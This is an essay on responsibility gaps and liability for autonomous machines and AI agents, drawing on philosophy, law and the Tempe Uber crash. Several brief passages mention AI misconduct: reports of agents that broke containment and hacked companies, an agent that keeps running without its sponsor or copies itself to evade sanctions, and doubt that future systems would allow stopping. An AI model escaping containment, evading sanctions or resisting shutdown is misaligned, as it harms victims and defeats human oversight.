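A better reply is that the same mismatch between small faults and large harms exists without autonomous machines. If a mechanic leaves a bolt loose and a bus crashes, his fault is small and the result is terrible. A hundred other mechanics may have made the same mistake that week and hurt nobody, and he isn't obviously much worse than they are. Automation could make this mismatch much more common, though. When a human driver kills someone while looking at a phone, the fault is serious and directly causes the death. If driverless lorries replace such drivers, there may be fewer deaths, but a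 larger share of them would result from minor faults in an office.

### Whether a gap would matter

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who worry about such gaps to say when they occur and why they are bad, though he doesn't deny that they exist.

Königs imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks. She can't control or predict what it does, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame because she was negligent, and she would be even more to blame if she had known that the risk was high or had wanted people to get hurt. Gaps can therefore arise only when everyone involved was careful and meant no harm. But careful people are usually blameless when an ordinary machine goes wrong, too. Königs wants an example of conduct that would be blameworthy with a conventional machine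 but is blameless with an autonomous one.

If we look only at the engineers, it is hard to see what automation changes. If the lorry's brakes had failed despite careful testing, its makers would have had the same excuse as for the mirror. But automation also removes the driver, who might have been to blame for failing to notice the woman's legs. This is a fair answer to Königs, and it is close to the test that compares the machine with a human who did the same thing. Königs objects that such comparisons are underspecified, since in some versions the imagined human would also have an excuse.

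A common fear about responsibility gaps is that companies will take less care if nobody can fairly blame them, make them pay or punish them. Königs replies that gaps don't protect careless people, who can still be blamed, made to pay or punished. This is convincing for an engineer who makes no effort, but less so for a company that does some testing and is deciding whether to do more, because Königs admits that nobody knows exactly how much care a new technology requires. He expects some people to get more blame than they deserve and others less. He regards this as a problem of finding out who is responsible, which exists without AI but may be especially acute with it.

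Königs also rejects Sparrow's claim that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. The usual rules require armies to attack only military targets, keep unintended harm proportionate and use the least harmful means available. A machine could comply with all of these even if nobody were responsible for what it did. Sparrow thinks that killing people disrespects them if nobody is responsible. Königs answers that an army can show respect in other ways, for example with a monument or a minute's silence, and most of all by sparing civilians, which might even require autonomous weapons.

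This is a good argument against an absolute ban, but a monument is a strange substitute for what Sparrow had in mind. A mother whose son died while surrendering might reasonably want to know who decided to send the machine and why. Königs briefly considers whether gaps are bad because they frustrate the wish to blame, and finds it odd to want more blameworthy people in the world just to satisfy that wish. He is right, but people can want an explanation from someone even when no one has done wrong.

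### Control over a risk

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) argues that an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon has more control than Sparrow allowed. It offers a demanding test, under which a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she didn't.

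A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound controls the bombing, even though the drone drops the bombs, because the same order would have had the same result in slightly different situations. Suppose she instead orders the drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it mistakes surrendering soldiers for a legitimate target. She doesn't control this bombing, because in a slightly different situation the same order would have led the drone to attack something else, or nothing. But she did control whether a drone that might bomb someone was on patrol. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome and thinks that control over it is enough control for responsibility.

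Himmelreich compares the commander with a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer can't control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him on that ground. However, he meant to kill, while the commander didn't mean to kill prisoners. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. The leader meant to save a life and may have decided well, but she must still answer for taking the risk.

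Himmelreich sets out the problem as three claims that can't all be true: the commander did not control this particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and she is responsible for the bombing. He rejects the third and holds her responsible for the risk she took. People who trace responsibility back to earlier choices, as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp do, can hold her responsible for the bombing itself by denying that responsibility requires control at the time of the bombing.

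The argument refutes the claim that the commander had no relevant control, but control over a risk is common. The haulage firm has it over everything its lorries might do, and so does anyone who lends a friend a car. Whether they are to blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable. Himmelreich accepts this and says his argument does not show when a commander is blameworthy. If she took a reasonable risk with a well-tested weapon, she has to answer for the massacre, but there may be nobody to blame for it.

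He extends the argument to a weapon that forms bad intentions of its own, which is closer to Sparrow's example. In his view, a commander who deploys the weapon takes this risk along with the others. That seems right if someone has told her about the risk. But an officer who accepts a known rate of misidentified targets has not obviously accepted the risk that the weapon will massacre prisoners on purpose.

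### Too many people to answer

Kiener argues that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this *strict* answerability because she need not have done anything wrong. Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own, meets both conditions.

To show that the driver really is answerable, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today and didn't, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver took every proper precaution, but the child still died. Kiener thinks the next best thing for the driver includes acknowledging his part to the parents, explaining what he did and assuring them that he takes other people's safety seriously. Dismissing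 the death as bad luck would add an insult to the harm.

Kiener offers this as the best explanation of the case, not as a proof, and he admits that most philosophers don't regard strict answerability as genuine moral responsibility. One could agree with him about everything the driver should do and still say that the driver has only acquired a new duty to the parents and isn't responsible for the death. In a later book, Kiener (2025) presents the case as a paradox of three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true, and he defends strict answerability as the solution.

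Many people meet the conditions when an autonomous lorry crashes. Engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have contributed to the crash, and all had some duty to guard against it. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

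Kiener says that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because responsibility is not divided among the people who share it. The strength of their duty to answer may depend on how much they contributed. He makes an exception for people whose contribution never took effect. If Dan's settings cause a crash that a fault in Carol's backup system would otherwise have caused, only Dan has to answer for it.

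The conditions may count too many people as answerable. In the mirror accident, the woman contributed to the collision by choosing to carry a mirror across the road at dusk, and pedestrians arguably have a duty to take care in traffic. Kiener allows that even the parents of the child in Williams's case might be answerable for their conduct. If so many people have to answer, the theory is of little help in deciding whom a victim should approach.

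Kiener sees this as a dilemma, because there are too many people to hold all of them answerable in practice, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that it is hard to blame any *one* individual for what a software agent does. In Kiener's terms, this might be a sign of abundance, because it can be hard to choose one person even when several are responsible.

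The second half of the dilemma seems less serious than Kiener suggests. It would be unjust to make one engineer take all the blame or pay all the damages, but asking her to explain her part to the victim's family is a much lighter burden, and by his own account she owes them that anyway. Kiener says that people who contributed more might have to answer first, which would make the choice less arbitrary, but he also notes that theories of causation disagree about who contributed more. He also suggests that someone suitable could step forward and take responsibility. The others then couldn't complain that the choice was arbitrary, though a company might prefer to put forward its most junior employee.

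### Answers instead of blame

Kiener's argument may seem to avoid the question of who is to blame. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that people in this debate mean different things by responsibility. Sparrow is mainly concerned with whether a machine can deserve punishment, and Kiener with the duty to explain and justify one's conduct. Kiener could therefore be right that dozens of people must answer for a crash, even if Matthias and Sparrow are right that nobody is to blame for it.

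Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and missing. No human is responsible for how the planets move, but we don't call that a gap. If people could count on a fair system of answering for harm, he argues, it is unclear what further purpose blame would serve. He doesn't want to abolish blame, which may be appropriate if an inquiry finds that somebody was at fault, but we shouldn't assume beforehand that the inquiry must find someone.

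This gives people who insist on blame some reason to explain what it is for. But Kiener offers no evidence that victims would be satisfied. The injured woman might hear from twenty honest people who each did their best, and end up angrier. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that AI can disrupt how people normally manage feelings such as resentment, so that victims suffer a second harm, an inability to make sense of what happened to them. This can occur whether or not there are real responsibility gaps. Explanations might help with that second harm, even if they don't give victims anyone to blame.

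### Splitting the concept

In 2025 Veluwenkamp proposed replacing the concept of a responsibility gap, which he considers defective, with the two concepts mentioned earlier. He calls them *epistemic responsibility gaps*, where it is hard to identify who is to blame, and *control misalignments*. He thinks the change would better guide the people who develop and oversee machines.

The proposal makes practical sense, because the two problems have different remedies. Königs's uncertainty about how much care an engineer owes is an example of the first, and better records or clearer standards might reduce it. A control-room employee who has to watch a dozen lorries but can't stop any of them in time is an example of the second, and needs fewer lorries or an earlier warning. But neither concept describes a case in which control was properly arranged, investigators know everything that happened,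 and the victim still feels that someone should be to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call this an accident, while the people who first worried about gaps would say that the new concepts leave out their problem.

*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) argues that the disagreement has more to do with how we think about responsibility than with new technology. It connects the disagreement to an older debate about the reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment and gratitude towards people for how they treat us. Some philosophers think responsibility depends first on a person's control and knowledge, and that resentment is a mistake when these are missing. On this view, the anger that remains after a blameless crash is not evidence that anyone is responsible. Others think that being responsible just is being a fitting target of these attitudes. On their view, the anger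 is harder to dismiss, though we would still need to ask whether it is fitting.

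## The view that responsibility must be assigned in advance

Some philosophers and lawyers accept that autonomous systems would leave responsibility gaps if we did nothing. They think we can close these gaps by deciding who will answer for a machine before it harms anyone.

Suppose a company that lets holiday flats uses a software agent to handle bookings, cleaning and heating. In January the agent turns off the heating in an empty flat to save money, relying on a forecast of mild weather. The forecast is wrong, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins £40,000 of stock in the bookshop below. The developer tested the agent carefully and the letting company followed the instructions, so both have a good excuse. If a court holds one of them responsible afterwards, it imposes a burden that party had no chance to refuse, charge for or insure against. A party that accepts the burden beforehand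 has had that chance, so it is much fairer to hold that party responsible.

Real agents have already raised the problem. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke containment and hacked other companies, and that the law doesn't make clear who is liable. In October, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts thought US law might not cover rogue agents. Congress was drafting bills. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found serious gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Someone may have been careless and so to blame for the break-ins, but because the law was unclear, the victims couldn't know whom to sue.

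### Accepting blame before deployment

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that neither the programmer nor the machine can fairly be blamed when a truly autonomous weapon kills prisoners. But they think he overlooked the possibility that a president or general could sign a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do, even if only this agreement connects her to a particular killing. Willingness to sign would be a condition of holding the office. If she worries about being punished, she has a good reason not to send the weapons, and if nobody will sign, the army shouldn't use them.

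They compare her to a ship's captain, whose job includes accepting blame for what her officers do. They admit that scapegoating works the same way, but think that free and informed consent makes the arrangement fair. If someone forces her to sign, the responsibility passes to whoever forced her. She should also get the credit when the robots behave well.

A cynic might say that once one leader has been punished, another will sign and the killing will resume. Champagne and Tonkens reply that people learn from experience, so fewer leaders would sign after a series of disasters. Their reply depends on leaders actually being punished, and heads of state rarely stand trial for what their armies do.

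The proposal would give the general a strong incentive to test the weapons, but it is less clear that it would make her blameworthy. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, rejects the proposal because blame requires fault. If the general was at fault, perhaps because she ignored a bad test result, she is to blame whether or not she signed anything. If she wasn't at fault, her signature can't change that, just as people don't become hateful by declaring that others may hate them.

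Champagne and Tonkens expect critics to say that responsibility requires a causal link to the act, and they deny that it always does. But Kiener's objection is about fault, and a general who deploys a weapon is already causally linked to what it does. A better reply would be that signing gives her new duties, such as studying the test results and withdrawing the weapons at the first sign of trouble. She would then be to blame for neglecting them. But if she carries them out and the robots still kill prisoners, there is again nobody to blame.

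Agreements can transfer costs. A woman who guarantees her brother's loan has to pay if he defaults, even though she didn't default herself. Punishment is harder to transfer. Criminal law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault, but Kiener points out that these are usually minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike killing prisoners. He adds that when the general takes office, she can't foresee what she will be punished for. Letting her decide case by case whether to accept responsibility would be fairer to her, but then she might refuse and leave the gap open. Champagne and Tonkens can answer that if she refuses, the weapons stay in storage, but this works only if someone can stop the army from using them anyway.

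Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable for a harm, though not blameworthy, even after it has happened. He compares this to promising. If I promise to help you move house, you gain some control over what I owe you, because you can hold me to it or let me off. People who have been harmed have a similar interest in someone owing them an explanation, and in deciding when that person has done enough. Only people who helped to develop or use the system can take on this duty, since a victim would learn nothing from a stranger's apology and might find it insulting. Kiener admits that people may not volunteer, but an employer could make taking on the duty a condition of certain jobs.

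### Makers and users

No one needs to volunteer to take responsibility for a machine if its makers already have a duty to answer for it. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that they do, even when they are not to blame. Similarly, if a child angrily pours hot gravy into his cousin's lap at a family dinner, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had failed to understand something about being parents.

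Goetze argues that the parents are morally entangled with what the child does because they brought him up, so it is unclear where their agency ends and his begins. Developers are similarly entangled with their systems. Even when a system learns for itself, someone chose the training data, decided what to reward and judged when training was finished. After a harmful failure, the developers should therefore do much of what a guilty person would have to do, such as apologising, explaining what happened, offering compensation where possible and correcting the system. They may also take some credit when the system does good.

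Goetze prefers this to making developers strictly liable. A court can order a developer to pay without deciding whether she deserves blame, and strict liability has no counterpart for praise. Professional codes could require developers to take responsibility, but these codes are weak in computing because a member expelled from a professional association can keep working, unlike a doctor found guilty of malpractice.

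The gravy example is persuasive, but it leaves unclear how strong the duty is. Goetze thinks entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. A programmer who is proud of her work would then owe the bookseller more than a colleague who did the same work only for the money, which seems wrong. Goetze could rely instead on the duties of the profession, which are the same for both.

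In *Responsibility before freedom*, MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke (2025) assign responsibility to the user, meaning whoever chooses to employ the machine for their own purposes. If you take a driverless taxi, the user is the taxi company, not you. Their argument starts from the idea that members of a society are free to act without interference only if they respect the same freedom in others and can be blamed or punished when they don't. A machine can't meet this condition, so it has no such freedom of its own. But the user can lend the machine their own right to act, and in doing so accepts responsibility for the results.

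They describe this as a restricted kind of responsibility, like that for unintentional wrongs. In their example, you help an old man load a sofa into his car and later discover that he was stealing it. They think you are responsible for enabling the theft, but not in the way you would be if you had stolen the sofa yourself. Most people would probably say you should help the owner get it back, but that it would be unfair to blame you. If so, lending a machine your right to act likewise creates a duty to put things right, without making you blameworthy.

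MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke deny that knowing about a risk is enough to make someone responsible. A tourist who knows she might be mugged on holiday isn't responsible for the mugging. But the tourist endangers only herself, whereas the letting company puts the bookshop at risk and keeps the savings on heating. That difference seems a better reason to make the company pay than any theory about lending rights.

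### Four legal tools

The law can assign the cost of an accident without first establishing blame. The bookseller could recover her £40,000 in several ways, which differ in what she has to prove.

To prove negligence, the flood victim has to show that the developer or the letting company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the flood. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains why both are difficult to prove. The agent might have failed because its developer was careless, or because even a well-made agent sometimes fails, and the people she is suing hold the evidence. The EU considered a rule that would have presumed a causal link once a victim had shown fault and harm, but didn't adopt it.

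Herbosch suggests borrowing an idea from medical malpractice. When it is unclear whether a doctor's carelessness changed the outcome, courts can award the patient the value of the lost chance. If proper testing would have prevented such a flood in four cases out of ten, the bookseller would receive 0.4 × £40,000 = £16,000. But she would get nothing this way unless the developer had been careless.

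Strict liability avoids this problem because she would only need to show that the agent caused the flood. The law already applies strict liability to some dangerous activities, and Goetze notes that in some cases it also covers damage by livestock. A farmer may have to pay for a trampled garden even if he maintained his fences. The agent is similar to livestock in that it moves around without anyone directing each step.

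Software agents don't automatically come under such rules. Herbosch explains that in US product law, a manufacturer is strictly liable for manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor in one car, but is generally liable for a design defect only if it could reasonably have made the product safer. Courts usually treat harmful AI outputs as design defects because the outputs come from training. Herbosch would treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, so that the developer would pay without proof of carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive instead counts software as a product.

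An employer is usually liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If a human caretaker had carelessly turned off the heating, the letting company would have to pay. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise companies could escape liability for mistakes by replacing their staff with machines.

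Employer liability is hard to apply to a program because it normally depends on the employee having done something wrong, and the law doesn't regard a program as capable of carelessness. A court could ask whether a human in the same position would have been careless, which is close to Himmelreich's test for a responsibility gap. But a caretaker who trusted an official forecast might not have been careless, so the bookseller could still lose. Employers also aren't usually liable for wrongs that have little to do with the job, so a company whose bookkeeping agent hacked a competitor might argue that it isn't liable for the hacking.

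Compulsory insurance ensures there is money to collect if the letting company goes bankrupt, although it doesn't decide who is liable. It can also prevent floods, because insurers can charge more for agents with a poor record, but a new agent has no record. Insurers also rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time. If the same agent manages heating in thousands of flats, one wrong forecast could flood hundreds of shops in a night.

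### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists and some lawyers would choose between these rules by the incentives they create. Herbosch assumes that a company deciding whether to make an agent safer compares the cost with the claims it expects to pay. The law should therefore put the cost of accidents on whoever can prevent them most cheaply, the "least cost avoider". For AI agents this will often be the developer, who controls the training and safeguards and can spread the expense over many customers.

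Suppose that the agent manages 10,000 flats, each above a shop, and that each flat has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a flood in a given winter. With £40,000 of damage each time, the expected loss is £40,000 ÷ 200 = £200 per flat. Each party could do something about it:

- For £30,000, or £3 per flat, the developer could make the agent check the flat's own thermometer before it turns the heating off. This would prevent nine floods in ten.
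- The letting company could send someone round in cold weather for £60 per flat, which would be equally effective.
- The shopkeeper could move her stock and put up waterproof covers for £150, which would halve the damage.

Whoever bears the loss will take a precaution if it saves them more than it costs.

| Who bears the loss | What they would do | Precaution, per flat | Remaining expected loss, per flat | Total, per flat |
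|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Change the software | £3 | £20 | £23 |
| Letting company | Inspect the flats | £60 | £20 | £80 |
| Shopkeeper | Nothing, since £150 would save only £100 | £0 | £200 | £200 |

Over 10,000 flats, leaving the loss with the shopkeepers costs £2 million each winter, compared with £230,000 if the developer bears it.

The middle row assumes that the letting company can't influence the developer. If the company could tell a safe agent from an unsafe one, it would pay £3 more for the safe one to avoid the inspections. This is why MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke think that making users responsible would also push manufacturers to make safer machines. But few small companies can judge how well an agent has been tested.

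Negligence law could give the developer the same incentive. Under what American lawyers call the Learned Hand test, it is negligent to omit a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The thermometer check costs £3 and could be expected to prevent £180 of harm, so a developer who left it out would be liable. The two rules differ over the remaining £20, which comes from floods that happen despite the check. Under strict liability the developer pays for these floods, while under negligence the shopkeepers bear the loss. People who worry about responsibility gaps have such accidents in mind, because everyone involved was careful.

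Sometimes the user is the least cost avoider. Herbosch gives the example of a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway. The more a user can understand the risks, the more of them the user should bear. Herbosch also warns against too much liability, because an early product may bring future benefits that its developer can't charge for. Nobody knows figures like £3 and 1 in 200 when an agent is new, so the argument can show who should look for cheap precautions but can't guarantee that they will find them.

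### Recent laws and a ruling

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is an attempt to settle responsibility in advance. Before a car may drive itself, the authorities must approve it and designate a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", as responsible for ensuring that it continues to drive safely and legally. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. This immunity ends if the car signals her to take over and she doesn't do so in the time allowed. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance. For vehicles with nobody in the driving seat, like the lorry in the mirror accident, the Act provides for licensed operators who oversee the journey.

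Regulators can fine the company or suspend its approval, and it is a crime for the company to misreport or withhold safety information. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The 2024 Act also requires safety principles that aim to make vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. We lacked this kind of independent standard when we asked whether the mirror collision was just an accident. But much of the Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government planned to bring it fully into operation in the second half of 2027, with small trials of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, drivers can't yet rely on the immunity.

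California has a narrower law, which applies to AI in general. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

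If the flood had happened in California, the law would have stopped the letting company from defending itself by saying that the agent turned off the heating on its own. The company could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, which is the excuse that matters most in Matthias's argument, and the bookseller would still have to prove her case.

The Munich Regional Court I went further in LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May about false statements in the AI summaries that Google displays above its search results. In January, two related publishing companies found that searching for a company name with the German word for "scam" produced a summary linking them to subscription traps and other dishonest practices. They said the AI had confused them with unrelated businesses. Their lawyers complained on 2 February, but a search eight days later still produced a similar summary.

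Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, and so was liable only after someone had told it of an obvious violation. It added that the system had since stopped producing the text. The court nevertheless ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google couldn't use the protection that EU law gives to companies hosting other people's material.

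According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the AI used its own words, that it made claims that appeared in none of its sources, and that victims would have no legal remedy if Google were not liable. The last point is an argument from a responsibility gap. If no website made the claim, the publishers have no website to sue, and only Google is left to hold responsible.

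The ruling is more limited than some reports suggest. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes it as an interim injunction. It orders Google to stop making the statements, not to pay damages. German law doesn't require fault for this kind of order, so the court could attribute the summary to Google without finding that anyone there had been careless. The ruling was also not final in June 2026, when Google told Xpert.Digital that it intended to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

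If the ruling stands, it could be expensive for Google. Schneier estimates that Google's AI produces 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the real number is probably lower, and most errors are harmless. But Google can reduce errors in its summaries much more cheaply than every company in Germany can search for false claims about itself, so the ruling fits the economic argument.

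### Making the AI itself answer

All these rules need a person or company to answer for the machine, but some agents may have no owner whom a victim can find. A law requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor wouldn't fully solve this, because an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its sponsor is gone. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* therefore proposes making some AI systems legal persons, so that victims could sue them directly.

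Making an AI a legal person wouldn't require anyone to decide whether it is conscious. Legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up, so an AI could have a duty to pay damages without having the right to vote. Maritime law offers a precedent. A ship can do great damage while its owners are far away or unknown, so the law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. If the owners don't appear, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an AI's money or stop its software from running.

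The main objection to AI personhood is that it would shield the people behind the machine from liability. Schneier describes how Air Canada refused to honour a discount its chatbot had promised a customer, arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The airline lost, but its argument might succeed under AI personhood. The letting company could register its agent as a legal person with £1,000 in its account, leaving the bookseller £39,000 short even if she won her case.

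*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* includes a partial answer. In ancient Rome, a slave owner could give a slave a separate business fund, called a *peculium*, which limited the owner's liability to the fund's value. An AI agent could likewise need registered capital or insurance before it was allowed to trade. This would protect the bookseller if the required sum were large enough, but critics fear that owners would keep the rest of their wealth out of reach, as the Roman rule allowed.

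Penalties can also be harder to enforce against agents than against ships. Seizing a ship puts pressure on its owner because it is expensive and he usually wants it back. A software agent could copy itself and return under a new name, much as some business owners close a company to escape its debts and open another. The paper suggests registering agents under permanent identities, requiring a deposit that they lose if they break the rules, and having the companies that supply the underlying models refuse service to agents under sanction.

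Most of this protection comes from the money set aside and the register, and a government could require both without making the agent a legal person. Personhood is useful mainly when there is nobody to sue, so a legislature could restrict it to those cases and let victims pursue any owner who turns up later. It would also have to check how the change affected existing law. California, for example, still allows defendants to point to the fault of "any other person or entity", so if an AI became a legal entity, a company could try to blame it after all.

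## Whether being able to stop a system makes someone responsible for it

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act ends a driver's immunity if her car signals her to take over and she doesn't. Sparrow thought that having a human approve every strike would solve the problem of robot bombers for a while, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want operators who can step in before a machine makes a mistake. These approaches all treat the power to stop a machine as a kind of control, and so as a way to meet the control condition.

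A person can be responsible for what a system does without being able to stop it. We blame whoever fires a bullet even though nobody can call it back, and an officer who sends a weapon beyond radio contact has chosen to give up the ability to recall it. Being able to stop a system also doesn't always make someone responsible for it. Train passengers can pull the emergency brake, but we don't blame them when the driver passes a red signal, because watching signals isn't their job. The difficult cases are those in which someone has both the job of watching a machine and a button to stop it.

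### What stopping a machine takes

Several people may be able to stop a driverless taxi, and they face different obstacles.

| Who | What they can stop | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rider | The taxi she is in | She may be asleep, and she has no duty to watch the road |
| Remote operator | Any taxi she monitors | She can't watch them all at once, and the connection may fail |
| Company | The whole fleet | It often learns of a problem only after something has gone wrong |
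| Regulator | The service, by restricting the company's permit | It relies on reports and may need days to act |

A person can prevent harm with a stop button only if they notice the danger in time to act, have the authority to use the button, and can stop the machine in a safe state.

Suppose a taxi is heading for a flooded underpass. A remote operator who is looking at another taxi's camera won't notice. If she does notice, but only her supervisor may halt a taxi with a passenger inside, all she can do is phone the supervisor. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe this as a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an operator has a duty but not the power to carry it out. If she has the authority but the picture reaches her only when the taxi is at the water's edge, she has no time to stop it. And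 if the taxi can only stop in its lane on a fast road, stopping it to prevent a drowning may cause a collision.

Someone who lacks any one of these has little control, even if she has all the others. An operator who presses the button too late makes no more difference to the outcome than one who has no button. (The button also has to work, and some people doubt that future systems would let anyone stop them.)

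But lacking one of them doesn't always excuse her. If the operator missed the flood because she was asleep at her desk, that is her fault. If she missed it because the company gave her sixty taxis to watch, the fault is mostly the company's. We therefore also have to ask why she couldn't stop the taxi.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

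| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, about 74 metres away, and an attentive driver would now have Herzberg in view |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
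| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movements and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside marked crossings.

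Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. The alarm came a second later, a fifth of a second before impact, which was too late for a person to react to it. Even then the car didn't brake hard, because its designers allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a collision, not if it would merely make one less severe.

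Vasquez had the authority to stop the car, and she could have switched the system off at any moment by touching the brake or turning the wheel. Braking would have been safe. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. According to the investigators, Vasquez was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers disputed this, saying she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone while the video played on another phone on the passenger seat.

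Uber had made it much harder for anyone in her position to prevent a crash. Five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because it might interfere with Uber's own radar. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the collision or made it less severe. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the videos. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and research on automation shows that people watch a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. The NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at this kind of monitoring.

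When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second operator back in the car and changed the frequency of its own radar so that Volvo's braking could stay on. Uber could therefore have taken both measures earlier, although the need for them is easier to see after a death.

The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. But the board doesn't assign blame. In the much narrower criminal case, prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 (Newsday, 2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that with only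 one person in the car, a crash had been a matter of time.

Both views could be right, since Vasquez had enough control to be at fault for not watching, and Uber controlled how much depended on her watching. People who trace blame back to earlier choices, as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp do, can blame the company's managers without excusing Vasquez. On either view there was no responsibility gap in Tempe, because at least one person was at fault. The complaint about the prosecution is that it dealt with only part of the fault.

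### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human in an automated system can act like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if she had little control over what it did, and the technology's reputation is protected.

One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the relevant tank. They had to infer it from a different tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a pipe that later clogged, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Newspapers attributed the accident to human error, meaning error by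 the operators rather than by the people who designed the control room. The operators were monitoring the reactor and had controls they could use to intervene, but the misleading readings kept them from knowing which ones to use.

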